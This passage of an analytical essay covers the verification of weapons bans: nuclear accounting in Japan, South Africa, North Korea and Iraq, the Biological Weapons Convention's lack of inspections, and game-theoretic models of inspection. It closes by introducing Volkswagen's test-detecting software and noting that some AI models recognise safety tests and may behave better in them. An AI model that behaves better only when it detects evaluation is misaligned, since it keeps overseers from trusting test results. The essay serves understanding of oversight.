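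Japan has had gaps of nearly this size. Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003) reported that the plant at Tokaimura had extracted 6,890 kilograms since 1977, 206 kilograms less than the operators had first estimated. An official blamed the shortfall mostly on measurement problems and miscalculation. He was probably right, but the material balance alone could not confirm this.

Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) argued that inspectors at the much larger Rokkasho plant, designed for up to 8,000 kilograms a year, would miss the loss of tens of kilograms annually. The arithmetic supports this if inspectors have only a yearly balance, but they also have cameras and seals and can balance the books more often. A weekly balance covers less material and so has a smaller error, which makes it good at detecting the loss of 8 kilograms at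 once but less good at detecting the loss of 20 grams a day. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that governments should forbid such plants unless they have highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect every significant diversion.

### South Africa opens its logbooks

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for use in mining. In 1974 its prime minister redirected the work towards a small nuclear deterrent. A pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, enriched the uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, above the natural 0.7%. When the government stopped the programme in November 1989, it had six complete bombs and parts of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990.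 By 6 September 1991 workers had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had made it. The safeguards agreement took effect ten days later.

The inspectors who arrived that November therefore found ingots in a safe. They could weigh and test them, so correctness was fairly easy to check. South Africa's initial report listed the uranium but, the Belfer Center at Harvard notes, did not mention the weapons programme. Many governments suspected one had existed, and the IAEA's member states asked Blix to verify that the inventory was complete. To do so, his inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant had ever produced.

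The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the agency's team checked South Africa's declaration. South Africa first offered only the pilot plant's operating records. The team asked for more and received the accounts, electricity figures going back to 1980, and the history of transfers between plants. Safeguards agreements require countries to keep such records for only five years, but by luck South Africa still had many from the mid-1970s.

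The team used the accounts to calculate a balance for uranium-235. All the uranium-235 that entered the plant in natural uranium had to leave in the enriched product, leave in the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, or stay in the equipment. The figures did not agree, probably because managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. The plant produced so much depleted uranium that a small error per kilogram added up. Because the uranium-235 content of the depleted uranium was uncertain by 15.6%, the balance could determine the amount of uranium-235 in the highly enriched product only to within about 256 kilograms, enough for several bombs.

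The team could also use the plant's operating records to estimate production. From its electricity use and the logs of which stages were working and when, they could calculate the most enriched uranium it could have made. The records also showed that technical problems had stopped all production of enriched uranium between August 1979 and July 1981. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) adds that operating problems kept the output of weapon-grade uranium below expectations. Inspectors who had calculated production from the plant's design alone might have concluded that South Africa was hiding material.

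A government could forge logbooks. The South Africans would not let the originals leave the country but allowed the team to take samples. According to PNNL's interviews, the FBI and agencies in other countries dated the paper and ink, and all their results matched the dates on the documents. An inspector who had reconstructed fifteen years of operations on a hand calculator said he had never doubted the records. He had come to recognise the habits of individual clerks and did not think anyone could fake them.

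This evidence was good but not fully independent, because the Atomic Energy Corporation supplied all of it, including the electricity figures. The corporation also withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect the suppliers' identities. In September 1992 the IAEA reported, cautiously, that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* quotes an American government report from January 1993 that still raised "serious questions about South Africa's compliance".

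The inspectors had also visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a metal shed with a large concrete ramp, were told it was a store and workshop, and found no sign of nuclear tests. No tests had taken place, but in the 1970s the weapons programme had dug two deep shafts there for testing.

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that on 17 March he had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and that they finished on 23 March. They destroyed most of the classified papers, including design and manufacturing information. Staff had never documented the dismantling of the first bomb, a demonstration device. They had also never tracked the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because they regarded it as ordinary metal.

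The surviving records were more useful for the question the inspectors had to answer. The Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built the bombs, had each recorded the highly enriched uranium that passed between them, and an audit of the transfers showed that all of it had come back. Armscor had also kept a logbook for each bomb, along with brief handwritten lists of the parts it had removed and some of the parts themselves, with their identification numbers. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, spent about four days in a vault comparing the logbooks, lists and parts. He worked with a Norwegian colleague who had lived in Belgium and could make out the Afrikaans.

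The inspectors then helped destroy the evidence. Perricos recalled following lorries full of the remaining papers into the desert, where they burned the lot. This made sense because the papers could have helped someone build a bomb, but it also means that nobody can repeat the check. Perricos's own notes went into Blix's safe, and he later said he did not know what had become of them.

The IAEA finally said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts matched what the pilot plant could have produced. Further work on the old records had reduced the gap in the uranium balance to a size that measurement error could explain. A gap at a second plant, which made uranium for power stations, was still unresolved. The inspectors still accepted the declaration, partly because South Africa let them go anywhere they asked. It had also given up the weapons before anyone forced it to, so it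 had less reason to lie. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes that the nuclear programme was the only one of the country's secret weapons programmes to go through international verification.

### Dating North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared a small amount of plutonium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor and must be chemically separated from the used fuel before it can be made into a bomb. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), North Korean officials said that they had done this separation once, at the Yongbyon nuclear centre in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods. They said it had produced about 100 grams, far too little for a bomb.

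North Korea let IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces inside the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The agency had only recently gained access, through its work in Iraq, to laboratories that could analyse traces collected this way. One of the IAEA veterans interviewed by PNNL said that the North Koreans "didn't know how powerful it was".

The traces contained a clock. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium and sets the clock to zero, after which americium builds up again at a known rate. Sturm, Richter and colleagues, in *Feasibility study for the development of plutonium reference materials for age dating*, set out the calculation. If A is the number of americium-241 atoms in a sample and P the number of plutonium-241 atoms, the time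 since separation is

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + A / P) years.

A plutonium sample with 5 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241 is about one year old, one with 10 is about two years old, and one with 16 is about three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, samples taken in mid-1992 should have contained about 10 or 11. But according to Albright, the IAEA's results indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

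Sturm and colleagues warn that this kind of dating gives a misleading age if the sample is a mixture of two materials or if the separation left some americium behind. Leftover americium makes plutonium look older than it is, so incomplete separation in 1990 might explain a date of 1989, but it could not explain 1991. Staff could have produced the 1991 date by purifying the old plutonium again, without using any more fuel. The dates therefore cast serious doubt on the story of a single operation, but they do not prove how much plutonium North Korea had made.

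But the inspectors had other evidence. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Chemical separation does not change that share, so it should have been the same in the purified plutonium and in the traces left in the waste, but it was not. Blix compared the two to gloves that did not make a pair. The most natural explanation was that some of the waste came from other fuel rods, whose plutonium North Korea had not declared.

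North Korea replied that the new waste had become mixed with waste from an experiment in 1975. That could account for some of the mismatch, though not for the readings from the glove boxes. North Korea provided few operating records to support this explanation. The IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Using intelligence reports as well as the inspectors' results, Albright thought 6 to 13 kilograms was possible, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. He also warned that published estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to underestimate the amount.

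Old waste might have settled the question, and American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites at Yongbyon that someone had disguised shortly before inspections began. One was a two-storey building whose lower floor was hidden behind banks of earth. Inspectors had visited it in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. When they asked to return and take samples from the lower floor, North Korea refused. It said both sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and it objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence.

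In February 1993 Blix showed the photographs to the IAEA's board, which demanded access. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council, a decision explained in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The board based its finding on the refusal of access and said the agency therefore could not rule out that nuclear material had gone into weapons, but it did not accuse North Korea of having a bomb.

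North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, just before it would have taken effect. The next-best evidence was the fuel in its small reactor, which North Korea said had been there since 1986. The inspectors wanted to sample rods from particular positions in the core, because the amount of radiation each rod had absorbed would show whether this was true. North Korea destroyed that evidence in May 1994, when it began unloading the rods at great speed. It offered samples from the storage pond afterwards, but the IAEA said the measurements would be meaningless without a record of where each rod had been.

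The United States prepared to seek sanctions, and former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium work, and an agreement that October promised it two modern power reactors. IAEA staff verified the freeze for eight years, but inspectors never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992. The Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* describes how North Korea removed the agency's seals and expelled the last two inspectors in December 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

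### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required the country to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. International inspectors were to supervise the removal or destruction of whatever they found, and economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled everything else.

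Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons, hid others, and denied having any biological weapons. In June 1991 inspectors caught Iraq driving away equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi guards fired shots to keep them back. That summer Iraqi crews secretly destroyed much of what they had hidden. They blew up or crushed missiles and bombs, poured chemical and biological agents into the ground, and kept few usable records. The resolution required Iraq to get rid of these weapons, but doing so without inspectors present violated it. Iraq admitted the destruction only in March 1992.

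When a government destroys its weapons without inspectors present, they find no weapons afterwards, just as they would if it had hidden them well. To prove the destruction, the government needs physical remains and a reliable figure for its original stock. Iraq had both for its Soviet-made Scud missiles. The Soviet Union had delivered 819, and missile engines survive being blown up and buried, so UNSCOM was eventually able to account for 817. Nerve agent and bacteria were much harder to verify. Soil tests might show what someone had poured into a pit years earlier but could hardly show how much, and the only figures for the original stock came from Iraq's own production claims.

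Iraq had made false claims about its weapons before. UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. About 17 tonnes remained unaccounted for. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. It also took inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm, where they found boxes containing more than half a million pages on its weapons programmes. Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding them.

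The papers filled many gaps, but they also damaged Iraq's credibility. For four years officials had said such records did not exist. When they later said they had no papers on some other subject, inspectors had good reason to suspect another hidden cache. Kamel told UN officials that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. This was mostly true, but few people outside the meeting knew he had said it until 2003.

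In July 1998 an inspector found a document at Iraqi air force headquarters that recorded the use of about 13,000 chemical bombs in the war with Iran. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. If the document was right, some 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, were unaccounted for. Iraqi officials took the document back. That December the inspectors left ahead of American and British air strikes, and none returned for almost four years.

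In November 2002, with Iraq under threat of invasion, the Security Council gave it a "final opportunity" and thirty days to make a complete declaration. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Blix, who now led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the council in January that most of it repeated earlier documents. The declaration did not resolve the question of the 6,500 bombs, although Iraq had finally handed over the air force paper. Iraq said it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it in 1991, but Blix had no convincing evidence of the destruction and some signs that Iraq had made more. About 550 mustard gas shells were also missing, and UNMOVIC had information that conflicted with Iraq's account of its work on the nerve agent VX.

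In February Blix told the council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that these weapons existed, although he could not rule it out either. Iraq began to help more actively. It dug up the remains of bombs it said it had destroyed in 1991, proposed soil tests at the dumping sites, and started to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly farther than 150 kilometres. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March.

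After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group could search the country freely. Its September 2004 report, produced under Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile that year, and apparently destroyed its remaining biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group found a small number of old chemical munitions, but no stockpile and no sign that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons. But Iraq had broken the limits on missile range, and Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended.

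The report also explained part of the anthrax problem. According to Iraqis the group questioned, scientists had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991. They did not tell the inspectors, even in 2003, because they feared what he would do to them, so better record-keeping alone would not have solved the problem.

### How far missing records led to war

The gaps in Iraq's accounts played a large part in the public case for war. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush said that Iraq once had material for more than 25,000 litres of anthrax and had never accounted for it. A week later Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent, and called the estimate conservative. Powell was treating weapons that nobody could trace as weapons that Iraq still had. These claims would have been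 much harder to make if there had been signed, witnessed records of the destruction in 1991.

Iraq was mainly to blame for this. It had destroyed the weapons in secret and then lied about them for years. After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators that he had feared looking weak to Iran, which gave him a reason to leave some doubt about his weapons. But Washington had also given him less reason to clear up old discrepancies, since he could expect punishment whether or not he complied. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made the removal of Saddam's government American policy.

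Even with perfect records from 1991, Iraq could not have answered the whole case for war, because much of it concerned what Iraq was supposed to have done since. American officials said, on the basis of intelligence, that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and had sought uranium from Niger. In 2005 an American commission found that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. ElBaradei had told the Security Council before the invasion that the Niger documents were forgeries and that the tubes were probably not for enrichment. Vice President Dick Cheney responded on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors had produced a clear result on the nuclear question, but it made no difference to the American decision.

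France, Germany and Russia had the same Iraqi declaration and list of gaps, and they wanted more inspections. Blix also wanted more, and said the remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". Supporters of the war replied that Iraq cooperated only because an army stood on its border, and the army could not wait there indefinitely. They were probably right about why Iraq cooperated, but that did not oblige anyone to invade in March. Britain's official inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that military action at that time was not a last resort.

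The missing records and earlier concealment explain why reasonable people suspected Iraq, but not why two governments thought suspicion was enough to justify war when others did not. Good records might have mattered most in London, where the government based its legal case on Iraq's failure to disarm. In Washington, where some officials also had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, good records might only have delayed the invasion.

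### Syria after Assad

Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013, under the framework that Kerry announced after the attack on Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 23 sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversaw their destruction. OPCW inspectors kept finding traces that the declaration did not explain, and Syria kept amending it. When Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the inspectors had raised were still unresolved. The new government invited them back, and they began work in March 2025. The OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme. By late 2025 its teams had visited about twenty, most of them never declared, interviewed people who had worked in the programme, and collected more than 6,000 documents. This evidence strongly supports the inspectors' suspicion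 that Assad's declaration was incomplete, but at the end of 2025 nobody could yet say how many weapons, if any, remained. Some evidence may be gone, because Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of Assad's fall. The OPCW's director general, Fernando Arias, warned that such strikes could destroy evidence and spread contamination.

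## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, or any device designed to spread them in war. (The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use.)

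Unlike the INF Treaty, which banned objects that an inspector could measure, the convention's ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the anthrax is the same in both cases. An inspector could learn little from the quantity either, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a few vials in days.

The convention has no inspectors, partly because its main sponsors did not think they needed any. Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in November 1969, when his advisers considered them unreliable and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Since the United States was disarming anyway, it seemed to lose little by signing a ban it could not check. A British draft of 1969 would have let the United Nations investigate complaints of germ warfare. The Soviet Union opposed inspection on its territory, and the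 text it agreed on with the United States in 1971 omitted those investigations.

A member that suspects another of violating the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an inquiry. No member had done this until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The United States denied it, and only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

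### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was starting a new biological weapons programme when it signed the convention. Smithson (2025) dates the secret order for the programme to 1971 in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, which draws on visits to 16 former Soviet weapons facilities and interviews with more than 100 of their scientists. In 1973 the leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian drug industry. The programme came to employ about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. These totals rest heavily on the memories of insiders, but nobody disputes that the programme was huge.

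Many Biopreparat plants also made medicines and veterinary products for sale, so their cover was partly true. Most of the staff did not know what they were working on, and new scientists thought they had joined ordinary research institutes. Those who earned more trust were told that the work was for defence against American germ weapons. Only those admitted to a third level of secrecy learned that it was offensive. Smithson records that one scientist vomited within minutes of learning about the weapons programme. An inspector who interviewed junior staff could have been misled even if they answered honestly.

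The best chance to expose the programme came early, on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's deputy director, was not there but recounted in his memoir what he had heard. He wrote that a worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but the supervisor failed to copy the note into the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

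Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in March 1980 but could not prove them, and the KGB took away the hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed the spores in. After the Soviet collapse, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had once found the meat story plausible, worked out where the victims had been on 2 April, the day of the release. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on the、day, a pattern that tainted meat could not explain.

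This evidence was excellent, and it included weather records, which people running a weapons programme would not think to falsify. But it took fifteen years to assemble, and by then Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

### Reciprocal visits

The programme came to light in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private. According to Smithson, Gorbachev had approved a billion-dollar plan for new germ weapons in 1987, the year he signed the INF Treaty.

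In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up and evaded questions, but the visitors still saw far more production capacity than vaccines seemed to require. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. Alibek, a member of the team, wrote that the trip convinced him the United States had no offensive programme, but his superiors wanted a report that said it had one. He resigned, and in 1992 he moved to the United States.

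Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme early in 1992 and ordered an end to it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits to each other's non-military biological sites, at any time, with the right to take samples and interview staff. Western teams visited Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then went to Britain and the United States, where they visited property of the drug company Pfizer. One Pfizer plant, in Indiana, stood on a site where the army had prepared to fill anthrax bombs during the Second World War, and the Russians treated it as evidence that the Americans had kept capacity in reserve. Pfizer disliked the experience, and American drug companies became warier of inspection.

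The agreement had put off dealing with military laboratories, the sites the West most wanted to see. Russia would open its own only in exchange for equal access, and the three governments never agreed on which sites that meant or what visitors could do there. The British and Americans also had wider reasons to avoid humiliating Yeltsin. The visits stopped in 1994, and the talks lapsed about two years later. Russia's main military biological institutes have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. In 2025 the State Department still maintained that Russia had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

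### The protocol of 2001

While the visits were failing, the convention's members were negotiating a protocol that would have subjected all of them to inspections. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, produced a complete draft in spring 2001. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities, including some vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short, pre-announced visits to randomly chosen declared sites. Any member that suspected a violation could also have requested an investigation, including at an undeclared site.

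On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that editing could not fix it. His government argued that the visits would not catch cheats. Any brewery or drug plant has equipment that could grow germs, the lists would cover only a fraction of such places, and a competent cheat would work elsewhere or clean up before the visitors came. It also warned that visitors could take trade secrets, such as a valuable microbial strain or the conditions for growing it, and learn which diseases American soldiers had no protection against.

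Supporters, including the European Union's members, argued that with visits in place, a cheat could no longer use a declared plant and would have to build a hidden one, which would cost more and give spies something to look for. Honest countries could also use the visits to clear themselves. Supporters did not claim that the visits would reliably find weapons. Under the ban on chemical weapons, inspectors already went into private factories, and companies could cover equipment or restrict access to protect their secrets.

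The American criticism was partly circular, because American negotiators had sought weaker visits to protect industry and biodefence. The United States did have real secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial parts. Officials called both projects defensive. Inspectors might have agreed, but they would have had to rely on what they were told about the purpose.

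Inspections of dual-use sites also produce false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 such sites and two belong to a weapons programme. If inspectors visited them all and found half the weapons sites and 5% of the others suspicious, they would have about 51 suspicious sites, one of which belonged to the programme. They would need further evidence to identify it.

The 1991 visits suggest that both sides were partly right. In a few days, the experts saw enough to doubt the Soviet account, even though the Soviets had cleaned the sites. But the experts knew where to go because Pasechnik had told them. Random visits would have been a poor substitute for his information, though they might have helped to test it.

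In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. No group has negotiated a protocol since.

### Forms without inspectors

Members have instead relied on an annual exchange of information called confidence-building measures, which they began in 1987 and widened in 1991. By 15 April each year, every government is supposed to send in a set of forms covering

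- its highest-security laboratories and biodefence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- its policy on publishing biological research
- its laws on biological weapons
- its past offensive and defensive programmes since 1946
- its plants that make human vaccines.

The convention does not require the forms, and nothing happens to a country that ignores them. In recent years a little over 100 of the 189 members have filed them, up from earlier decades, when most did not.

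The forms are governments' own declarations. The convention's small support office in Geneva collects and circulates them but has no authority to check whether they are correct or complete. Some governments do not let the public read theirs. Outsiders can compare the published forms with scientific papers or company records, and a sudden change from one year to the next may be worth asking about. But the Soviet Union also submitted forms while Biopreparat was operating. NTI's *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (2025), from an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats, identifies the lack of robust ways to assess compliance as the convention's main constraint.

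### When inspection reveals too much

The dispute over the protocol resembles many others in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control agreements fail when inspections good enough to catch cheating would also expose secrets that the inspecting side could exploit. They model this trade-off between transparency and security mathematically, with one state that may arm and another that may monitor it.

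Leaving aside the discount that states put on the future, the first condition for a deal is that cheating must not pay:

(a + (1 − a) × m) × R ≥ a × G − k.

Here a is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that monitoring catches the programme if it doesn't succeed. G is what the cheat gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. R is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses if caught. Suppose G is 500, k is 5, R is 100 and a is 10%. Monitoring must then catch at least 39% of unsuccessful attempts in each period. If a doubles to 20%, the figure rises to 94%, so weapons that a state can make quickly need much closer monitoring.

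The second condition limits how strict inspections can be. Suppose inspections that catch 30% of attempts already reveal so much that the other side would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has seen. The inspected state will then refuse anything stricter, and no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, because the minimum is 39%. If the limit is 60% instead, they can agree on any level between 39% and 60%.

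Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three sets of negotiations, using official papers, memoirs and earlier histories to establish what governments thought inspections would reveal. In the 1930s the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would show France how few supplies Britain had. Spies could count battleships without inspections, and the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. In the INF talks, the two sides reached agreement after settling on inspections that exposed less. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the service that both hid weapons and guarded his life. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams and was trying to overthrow him.

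The Iraqi case is a persuasive example of why an innocent party might refuse inspection, but the article's claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off goes too far, because Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. The three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but there are only three, they were chosen for the article, and the germ weapons ban is not one of its cases.

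The convention fits poorly with the model, which predicts no agreement where spies and satellites cannot verify compliance and inspectors would see too much. The most likely explanation for why states signed anyway is that the Americans of 1972 thought they had little to gain by cheating. Soviet leaders, however, expected to gain a great deal. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that a finished weapon is discovered immediately, and neither is true of biological weapons.

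### When peaceful and military work look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology make this trade-off worse or better. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. The other is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals much more than compliance when the technology is widespread. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

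In *Dual-Use Threats*, Harris gives an example of how alike peaceful and hostile uses of biology can be. Australian researchers looking for a contraceptive to control mice reported in 2001 that they had accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus. Their work showed how someone might build a more dangerous germ. Inspecting their laboratory beforehand could not have revealed a hostile purpose, because they had none.

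To test their claim, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so the list produced 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on both properties and compared the ratings with the history of arms control. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, and biotechnology since 1953, when molecular biology took off. The only agreement they found among the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count in favour of their theory because its verification was so poor.

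That standard is lenient, since failed negotiations and signed treaties both count as support. The technologies that moved between categories provide better evidence. In 1964 long-range missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed over inspection. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the superpowers agreed on limits. Military and civilian satellites instead grew more alike and more common, and as they did, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

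Chemical weapons are harder for the theory to explain. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as tools of specialised military units, based on technology used throughout the civilian economy. Yet they place chemical weapons outside the dead zone because of their narrow military role. States did agree to inspections for chemical weapons in 1993, with limits that industry had demanded to protect its secrets. Germs are harder to inspect than chemicals because they reproduce and are needed in smaller amounts, but politics may also help explain why only chemical weapons became subject to inspections. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology alone does not settle the outcome. Their forecast that AI will be just as hard to control may depend on whether AI chips are easier to count than microbes.

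Inspections of biological weapons programmes can work when the inspectors have enough power. Smithson points out that UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme among ordinary biological facilities, which contradicts the common view that such inspections are useless. The inspectors had suppliers' records of Iraq's purchases, the backing of the Security Council and years of access to a defeated country. No government would voluntarily accept inspections under those conditions.

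### A verification system "that everyone can trust"

At the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, members set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention and put compliance and verification back on the agenda after two decades. They asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It was also to address the duty to share biology for peaceful purposes, which many poorer countries care about more than inspections. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that the convention leaves each member to decide what that duty requires. The group works by consensus, so one objection can block any decision. In December 2024, members nearly agreed to create new bodies for cooperation and scientific advice.

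On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not say how it would work. A newsletter essay that favours the idea, Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, reports that the State Department has since described possible uses to diplomats in Geneva. The essay's own version would search DNA databases for signs of engineering, track scientific papers, money and orders for equipment or synthetic DNA, sample air and water, and use epidemic models to tell natural outbreaks from deliberate ones.

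Most of this is monitoring rather than verification. Purchase records look the most promising, given what they revealed in Iraq. Public databases would be less useful for detecting another Biopreparat, because its scientists would be unlikely to upload their work. Software that reads millions of records will also flag many innocent laboratories, and someone would have to visit the flagged sites to tell which are innocent. The essay tests its method on the origin of Covid-19, which is a poor test because there is no agreed answer to check the result against.

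AI might make it possible to verify compliance without exposing a state's secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party trusted by both sides could see everything and report only whether a state was complying. An AI system could in principle do the same. Russia and China would still have to believe that an American system reported nothing else to Washington and that nobody had tuned it to report false violations.

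More than a year after Trump made his proposal, the convention still had no independent body capable of verifying compliance, as Prior (2026) observed on 1 November in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Meanwhile, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, was bringing diplomats and scientists together to discuss more modest steps. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes discussions ranging from scientific advice to practical tools. In late November, Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argued that new measures must also cover threats to farming and equipment and the risks that AI creates, which would give any future inspectors more to look for.

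## Volkswagen's diesel engines and AI models that recognise a test

Car regulators had almost everything the Biological Weapons Convention lacks: a legal limit in grams, a standard test, and the power to keep a car off the market. Volkswagen still evaded them for about seven years, because software in its diesel cars could detect a test. AI developers now have a related problem, because some of their models can recognise a safety test and may behave better in it than in real use.

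### A test that every carmaker knew

The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help to form smog. Adjusting a diesel engine to produce less NOx tends to increase soot or fuel consumption. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless cut the NOx limit for diesels by more than 90%, starting with the 2007 model year, and stopped allowing them a higher limit than petrol cars.

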